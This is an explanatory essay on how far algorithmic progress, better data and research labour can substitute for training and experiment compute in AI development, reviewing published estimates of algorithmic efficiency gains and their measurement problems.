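# How far compute and algorithmic progress substitute for each other in AI advancement

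## What it means for compute and algorithms to substitute for each other

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A developer trains a network by running it on examples, often text from the web, and gradually adjusting the numbers so that its predictions improve. The finished model's capability depends mainly on the amount of computation used in training and the quality of the methods and data. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computation used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Meanwhile, researchers have kept finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation.

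Compute and algorithms have grown together, so it is hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. People often combine two questions when they ask whether algorithms can "substitute" for compute, and the two may have different answers. The first is whether better algorithms can replace the computation used to train a capable model. For example, could a developer with a tenth of the chips catch up by using better algorithms? The second is whether more researchers, or better ones, can replace the computation used to find better algorithms. For example, could a laboratory with brilliant researchers and few chips find them?

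Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on how far algorithmic progress can substitute for compute, because a chip shortage would cause much less delay if better algorithms could make up for the missing computation. The effect of laws that regulate models according to the computation used to train them also depends on this. As algorithms improve, equally capable models need less computation and can fall below a fixed threshold. If finding these improvements takes little computation, controls on chips will do little to slow algorithmic progress.

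### Three uses of compute

In AI, "compute" means computation in bulk, usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "compute" in discussions of AI progress and limits the paper's conclusions to one of them. Much confusion comes from arguments that switch between these meanings.

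Training compute is the computation used to produce a single model for people to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. It estimates that GPT-4o, a smaller OpenAI model, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Before a developer commits to a run of that size, its engineers test the ingredients in other runs, often called derisking runs, which use experiment compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The remainder also covers the generation of artificial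 training data and models that the companies never released, so not all of it is experiment compute in the strict sense. The figures are also in dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time than final runs do, so the split in FLOP is probably less lopsided. Even so, these companies appear to spend several times as much on exploration as on final runs.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers them, but a model can also do research, and then inference compute provides something close to labour. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, meaning models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

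### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute that a given capability requires. Cunningham and colleagues write A for algorithmic efficiency and define it as the inverse of that requirement. In their example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If A was 1 in 2019, it was therefore 700 in 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that the price of matching GPT-2 on a broader test of ability also fell, from about $43,000 to $73 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). That fall doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone, because it also reflects faster chips and cheaper rental.

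The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data lowers the compute requirement just as a better training method does, and most measurements cannot separate their effects. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that data may account for most of the gain, so it prefers the term "software progress".

With C for training compute, effective compute is the product

A × C

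measured against the algorithms of some fixed starting point, where A equals 1. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP at that starting point. If researchers then raise A to 10, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP gives the same effective compute and, on this way of counting, an equally capable model. A tenfold gain in A offsets a tenfold cut in C. The developer could also keep the budget at 10²⁵ FLOP and get the model that would once have taken 10²⁶.

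Developers have both matched existing models with less compute and gotten better performance from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and that V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta. It also reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

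In such cases A and C are substitutes in the everyday sense, but economists define the word more narrowly, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. For A × C, σ is exactly 1. If a developer could buy algorithmic efficiency and compute by the unit, the cheapest way to reach a given value of A × C would always be to spend equally on both. If compute then became one percent more expensive relative to efficiency, the ratio of C to A would fall by one percent.

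The trade cited as proof that algorithms and compute are substitutes is on the border between substitutes and complements. At σ = 1, a large enough rise in A can offset any fall in C except a fall to zero, because zero times any efficiency is zero. A higher A also makes each additional FLOP worth more, which is one reason developers have not bought fewer chips even though better algorithms could replace some of their compute. Epoch AI points out that spending on compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms were improving. The methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should also improve runs much larger than DeepSeek's own.

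The elasticity of 1 is also true by definition, because describing an innovation by a single factor A already assumes it. Researchers can, however, test whether one value of A holds at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the product form relies on this, and they cite evidence that large runs gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. If A rises with C, a developer who cuts compute tenfold loses some of the algorithmic gain too.

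The formula also fails for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of BERT's training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold rise in A, but the method works only because somebody had already trained BERT. Distillation lets developers copy the capabilities of the largest existing model with less compute, but it doesn't show what a better model would look like. Other methods can improve on the best models without more training compute. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less training compute, although OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each earlier generation.

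### Using an algorithm and finding one

The product A × C takes the algorithm as given. A developer who learns of a method ten times as efficient, often from someone else's paper, can use it at once. But finding algorithms is a separate kind of production, and its inputs are researchers, who supply the ideas and code, and experiment compute, which runs the tests.

Algorithms can therefore replace compute in training even if researchers cannot replace it in research. Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand experiments and finds an algorithmic change that cuts the compute needed for every later training run by nine tenths. A rival without enough compute for those experiments might have missed the change, however many people it hired. Conversely, a researcher could work out an idea on paper, with hardly any experiments, that might help only in an enormous training run.

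Intuitions differ on whether extra research labour can make up for limited compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that researchers can use extra labour to choose and design experiments more carefully, so that a laboratory learns as much from fewer of them, or to run small-scale tests that prepare for the large ones. Sceptics reply that an idea sooner or later needs a trial that uses a lot of compute. They have some support from a University of Chicago team's review of past innovations, which found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, as one of the team's members reports for Epoch AI. But laboratories such as DeepSeek have produced methods of their own with less compute than the leaders, which Epoch AI describes as an attempt to out-think better-resourced rivals. Neither kind of case settles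 much, because DeepSeek still had many chips by a university's standards, and a review of what researchers did with abundant compute cannot show what they would have managed without it.

Experiments are small training runs, so better algorithms should reduce the compute each one needs. Algorithmic progress would then loosen the limit on research even without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

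Whitfill and Wu offer a model in which this does not help. Progress in their model depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which are tests at the scale of the largest current models or informative about that scale. Suppose a laboratory has nine units of experiment compute and its final run uses one unit, so it can run nine full-scale tests. If A rises tenfold, its experiment compute becomes equivalent to ninety of the old units, but its next final run uses the equivalent of ten, so it can still run only nine tests at the new scale. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, the laboratory can run 9,000 informative tests both before and after the improvement.

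The disagreement is therefore about what researchers need to test. Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that research needs if researchers can learn enough from models only as capable as last year's, or from models at ever smaller fractions of frontier scale, but not if they have to test each generation near its own scale.

### A formula for research effort

To ask how much a shortage of experiment compute would hold research back, economists usually reach for the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function. Let K be experiment compute, L research labour, and F the research effort that they produce together. Then

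F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas and which is a product, like A × C. As σ approaches 0, F approaches the smaller of K and L, so in the limit adding more of the plentiful input does not increase F.

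In terms of prices, σ measures how much a laboratory changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative price changes. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' wages, and a laboratory adjusts its mix to keep costs down. With σ = 2.58, it ends up with about six times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 1 it has twice as much, with σ = 0.5 about 1.4 times as much, and with σ = 0 it does not change the mix. Whitfill and Wu use this relation to estimate σ from the wages, chip prices and headcounts of AI companies. They get two very different estimates, 2.58 and a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero.

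In this example, compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 with equal weight, so F is 1. Labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 1.98. With σ = 2.58, ρ is about 0.61. Raising 100 to that power gives about 16.8, the average of 1 and 16.8 is 8.9, and raising 8.9 to the power 1/ρ gives an F of about 35.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with labour at 100 | Research effort as labour grows without limit |
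|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | about 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed stock of compute sets a ceiling on output that no amount of labour can exceed. How soon that ceiling matters depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour brings output close to the ceiling. At 0.83, the same increase brings output to less than a fifth of the ceiling, so a laboratory could keep gaining from extra researchers for a long time. Forethought thinks the true value most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and therefore expects scarce compute to slow research only after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

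A hundredfold rise in labour becomes relevant once AI systems can do the work of human researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if one AI researcher needs c units of inference compute to run with the starting algorithms, a laboratory can run A × (inference compute)/c of them. The model adds these to the human staff in L, so inference compute enters the formula as labour, while experiment compute is K. Better algorithms therefore increase the number of AI researchers without adding chips for their experiments.

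The outputs in the table also depend on the weights. Equal weights mean that, today, one percent more compute would help research as much as one percent more labour. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead, a hundredfold increase in labour yields 4.6 at σ = 1, less than half the figure in the table. The formula also may not hold for changes this large. Forethought notes that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested whether σ stays constant when the ratio changes a hundredfold.

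Tadepalli raises a different problem, with L itself. Measuring labour as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. In Tadepalli's example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, which seems right. If some research tasks are beyond a given AI system, running more copies of it will not get them done, and the 100 in the example would overstate the laboratory's gain even without a shortage of compute.

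## How algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers mostly estimate algorithmic progress by comparing released models on their date, test score and training compute, because algorithmic efficiency can't be measured directly from a finished model. Nearly all the estimates are therefore observational, rather than based on experiments such as training a 2019 design with the amount of compute used in 2026. Many companies also keep their training compute secret, so the compute figures are often estimates themselves.

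Given a list of models with their performance and training compute, researchers can track the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance over time, or fit an equation to all the models at once. For language models, both methods suggest that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, but the estimates are so uncertain that yearly factors of two and fifty are both possible.

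### Following the least compute for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in an analysis for OpenAI, measured how much compute later neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs. They ran open-source versions of well-known networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and at each date kept only the network that had needed the least compute so far. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which is a halving every 16 months, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Better chips alone, improving at the pace of Moore's Law, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period.

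"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found faster gains over shorter periods. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. OpenAI surpassed its own Dota 2 program three months later with five times less compute.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), of Epoch AI, point out that an old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. To reach a hard target, the old method might need an impractical amount of compute, so newer methods seem to save almost all of it. They calculate that moving from an easy target to a hard one can change the estimated rate about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown also acknowledged that measuring progress from AlexNet onward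 leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, which may have been to make its level of accuracy feasible, though still with a lot of compute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies this method to language models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index that averages ten common tests. For each of several levels on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of each line shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was close to 60-fold.

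Many of these lines pass through only a handful of models. At one level, with two models five weeks apart, the slope was about 2 a year, and at another it was about 30,000. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute, which implies a factor of 5¹² a year. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median did not change, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Overall, Scher expected 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

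Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress. It measures only how quickly a follower can match an existing model, though people often use it to answer broader questions. The follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A laboratory trying to build the world's best model has none of these advantages, so it could gain much less from a year of new algorithms.

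### Fitting an equation and dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to about a hundred image-recognition networks, relating performance to compute, the amount of data and the state of algorithms at the time. They estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

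Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They measured performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Their equation, as described in Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), has a floor that no model can get below, plus one term that shrinks as the network gets larger and another that shrinks as it trains on more text. Both terms also shrink at a steady exponential rate with the calendar year, and that shrinkage is the algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, an often-quoted figure. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was on the order of 22,000-fold, which averages nearer 2.5-fold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly figure runs from 1.5 to 64.

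Researchers can also use an equation of this kind to estimate how much of an improvement came from each input, but the contribution of one input depends on what is already in place. Suppose an old network scores 40%. With more compute it would score 50%, with better algorithms and the old compute 60%, and with both 90%. If compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the algorithms then add 40. If the algorithms come first, they add 20 points and compute then adds 30. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings, is an input's average contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 20 points for compute and 30 for algorithms, which add up to the full gain of 50.

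By this rule, Erdil and Besiroglu credit about 45% of progress in image recognition to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer. A Shapley decomposition attributes 32% of the differences between all 809 models to compute. Progress shared by all developers accounts for between 3% and 10%, depending on which models are included. For the best models, the paper attributes 80–90% of performance to compute.

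These shares depend on how much each input happened to grow, so a small share for algorithms doesn't mean they matter little. Over the period, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about four fifths of that combined growth. If developers had raised compute only 7.5-fold, the two would have contributed equally. The shares therefore don't show how far algorithms could have replaced compute if chips had been scarce.

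The same data show large compute savings at lower performance levels. The compute needed for a modest score (15%, after correcting for guesses) fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After adjustment for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

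### Estimates since 2025

A single test is a poor basis for a long trend, because models soon reach its maximum score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of algorithms and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family differ in size but share their methods, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute requirement fell about sixfold a year.

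The least reliable part of the formula is k. The formula attributes more progress to algorithms when compute has less effect on capability. The four models in the Llama 2 family alone give a rate of 4, and the four in the Llama 3.1 family alone give a rate of 20. The intervals for these two estimates together span 1 to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Within two families of models, 1% more compute lengthened it by about 0.45%. On those figures, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce the trend. Training compute actually grew four- to fivefold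 a year, so better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about 3. The paper's own estimate, calculated from the models METR had tested, is 3.5, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed this research in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That is well above the 2024 figure, partly because it includes post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after first training it to predict text. Ho adds that the guess might change from one day to the next.

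| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
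| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 tests combined | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 20× (overall judgement) | 2–200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho | All training, including post-training | 10× (overall judgement) | 2–50× (80%) |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, so the spread between them exaggerates the disagreement. The last two are forecasts or judgements informed by the others, so they shouldn't count as extra evidence.

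### Differences between laboratories

Whitfill's note raises a problem with the statistical method that more data of the same kind would not fix. In the 2024 language-model equation, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good algorithms in a given year. But some laboratories are ahead of others, and those with better algorithms may also choose different amounts of compute.

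Whitfill shows what follows with a simplified version that looks only at the amount of training data, D:

log(loss) = constant − β × log(D) − δ × year

One more year lowers the loss by as much as multiplying the data by e^(δ/β), so δ/β is the rate of progress. If the laboratories with the most data, and hence the most compute, also have the best algorithms, their models do better for both reasons. Of the two, the equation includes only data, so fitting it attributes the whole improvement to data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low.

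The opposite can also happen if a laboratory with excellent algorithms leads the field with a modest run and sees no reason to pay for a larger one, while a weaker rival makes up the difference with compute. Large runs then look less useful than they are, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high.

The error could be large in either direction. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithmic quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed suggest that the 2024 paper's estimate was too high, because they put β at about 0.37, compared with the paper's 0.04. Taken at face value, that difference means the paper overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a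 year. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating, but Whitfill presents this calculation as only a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

Later work makes a correction that large hard to believe. Ho, Denain and colleagues and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker both estimate the effect of compute from families of models with the same algorithms, which avoids this bias in the slope, and they still find gains of 6-fold and 3.5-fold a year, respectively. Mertens and colleagues allow each developer its own level of efficiency. They find a 7.5-fold gain shared across developers over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year.

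Each company's choice of which models to make large could still bias the estimates. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end of their study period, was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start, was relative to Meta's. If companies usually rush their largest models or spend longer refining their small ones, the estimates would still be somewhat too high. However, all the major developers in the study were more efficient than the small developers, which biases the estimates in the opposite direction.

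### How much of the gain is better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would use its compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. Ho doubts that changes in network design could explain a gain that large. Two possible explanations are that a few innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs, or that the gains came mostly from data.

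In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues, largely from experience in the field, that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Qwen3, a 2025 model from China, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although the two have almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a great deal of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, which its makers designed around the skills that tests measure. Millidge also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data and have revenues of around $1 billion each.

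If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress may be narrower than it looks. Llama 2 might still know more about obscure web forums, but benchmarks don't test that. Data aimed at a benchmark can reduce the compute needed for a given score more than it reduces the compute needed for other abilities. Ho expects this to lower the true rate of progress only slightly, because models transfer some of what they learn to new tasks.

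Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed. Patel and Han (2026) did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, six years of progress cut the compute requirement 12-fold through better data and 3.7-fold through better recipes.

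The compute savings from newer recipes and newer data overlap. If they multiplied, the newest recipe with the newest data would need about 44 times less compute than the oldest recipe with the oldest data. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 per year, which compounds to a factor of about 15 over the six years. Their yearly rate is about half the threefold rate in the 2024 paper.

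The split may be different in the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small network has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large one may gain more from extra text than from cleaner text. Many changes to training recipes are also meant to keep very large runs from failing, so they help little at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute OpenAI probably used for GPT-4o. But the experiment left out synthetic text and material that companies buy from experts, so it probably understates the contribution of data.

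*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reaches a similar view by combining estimates of the gains from known innovations. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, allows a factor of 3 for networks that run only some of their parts on each piece of text, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for tricks missing from the list. Multiplied together, these give a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the gains from adopting the Transformer and correctly balancing its size and data.

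Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that figures like this count some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, buy many more chips, find that it can now use only 40%, and then get back to 60% through better engineering. The engineers might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts it twice, because the growth in compute already assumes that the chips stay as busy as before.

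The best available evidence suggests that data contributed more to progress than training recipes did, at least for small models. Recipes may still matter substantially, however. In image recognition, the networks that Hernandez and Brown compared all learned from the same ImageNet pictures, which partly controls for data, and the compute requirement still fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

The split matters for substitution because the two kinds of progress require different resources. A developer can copy a published recipe for free, but expert-written examples cost money each time, and generating synthetic text takes inference compute, often on a model that is already very capable.

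### Distillation and reasoning

Distillation shows most clearly how measured progress depends on which compute is counted. Researchers normally leave the large model's training compute out of the total for the small model that learns from it, so distilled models such as DistilBERT make algorithmic progress look faster.

Whether to include distilled models depends on whether the question is about catching up to the best models or improving on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them, while Scher deliberately included the advantage they bring in the catch-up rate. The sixfold figure without them suggests that distillation does not explain most of the measured progress, although developers do not always disclose it. Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

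Reasoning models also complicate the measurement of algorithmic progress. These models, which OpenAI first released in late 2024, are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. In a 2025 analysis that Epoch AI lists, Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models were equivalent to roughly a tenfold gain in compute efficiency on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. This gain came from one change in method and is not an annual rate. Many older estimates omit it because they cover only text prediction.

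Part of that gain comes from replacing training compute with inference compute. A reasoning model writes far more text for each answer, so it needs less training compute to reach a given score but more inference compute per query. This saves compute overall if the model has few users, but over billions of queries the extra inference could use more compute than the training it replaced. Training compute alone was once a fair measure of the resources a capability required, but it has become a worse one since 2024.

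### Falling prices and the GPT-2 example

People often cite falling prices as evidence of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

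These are prices for running a model and do not directly include training compute. They fall when chips improve, when competition cuts into profits, and when a small distilled model can do the work of a large one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, to remove the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms.

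This matches the threefold rate for training in the 2024 paper, but the agreement is a coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Byrnes thinks that distillation explains most of their figure. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs. A small model can then reach a score that used to require a large one, even if no one has found a better way to train the large model.

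Estimates of how far the resources needed to match GPT-2 have fallen require the same care. Cunningham and colleagues attribute all of their 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 to algorithms, but they express it as training time, which also falls when chips get faster. Karpathy's price for matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold, and that drop certainly includes hardware gains.

Byrnes roughly breaks down the factor of 600: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better data. All four are guesses, though the first rests on Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. Excluding hardware leaves a factor of about 100. A strict count of FLOP also excludes the software that makes fuller use of the chips, because it saves money and time but doesn't change the number of operations. That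 leaves a factor of about 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year.

The 700-fold figure is therefore best taken as an upper limit. If algorithms and data account for a factor of about 40, the rate is close to the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in their own small models. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and neither result shows how much compute the same improvements would save in a run thousands of times larger.

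## Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Most of the estimates in the previous section treat an innovation as a fixed multiplier. They assume that a method that halves the compute needed for a small training run will also halve it for a run a million times larger. Researchers call this multiplier the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to raise training compute to get the same improvement without the innovation. An innovation is scale-dependent when its gain changes with the size of the run. The most important change in language models since 2012 was probably scale-dependent, and developers with little compute gained much less from it than developers with a lot.

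### Two curves with different slopes

A language model's loss falls toward a floor as training compute rises. The part of the loss above the floor roughly follows a power law:

loss above the floor = a × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a and α are constants that depend on the training method. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line with steepness α. A method with a larger α gains more from each increase in compute.

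Suppose an old method needs 100 times more compute to halve its loss above the floor, a new method needs only 10 times more, and the two perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A researcher who tested both at that scale would see no difference. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new method halves that loss, while the old method would need 10¹⁷ FLOP to do the same, so the compute gain is a factor of 10. With 10¹⁷ FLOP, the new method halves the loss again, while the old one would need 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 100. At 10¹⁴ FLOP, however, the new method is worse, and the old one could match it with a tenth of the compute.

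If the two lines were parallel, the gain would be the same at every scale. In general, the gain is proportional to C^(α_new/α_old − 1), where C is the compute used with the new method. The exponent is 0 for parallel lines and 1 in the example.

The best-studied case is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a compact memory of what it has read. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together, using a mechanism called attention to relate each token directly to the earlier ones.

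### Accounting for the gains since 2012

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component at a time to see how much it contributes. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), they measured the compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

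Most of the components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44 in compute, and a newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17. Changing how the network keeps its internal values in a stable range saved a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, a procedure for adjusting the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67 compared with an older optimiser. Changes to the schedule for the size of these adjustments saved less than 5%.

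The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare swapping an old component into a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Such swaps therefore exaggerate how much the component has improved. For the changes made since the first Transformers, they predicted a gain of 3.55 and measured 1.33. However, the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7, so the later changes may overlap much less.

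The total at small scale was about 76, even including estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that run only some of their parts on each token. The 22,000 figure is about 290 times larger.

To see whether scale could explain the difference, the team trained three kinds of model at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers with four components changed back to older designs. The team trained all three on the same web text and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, separately for each.

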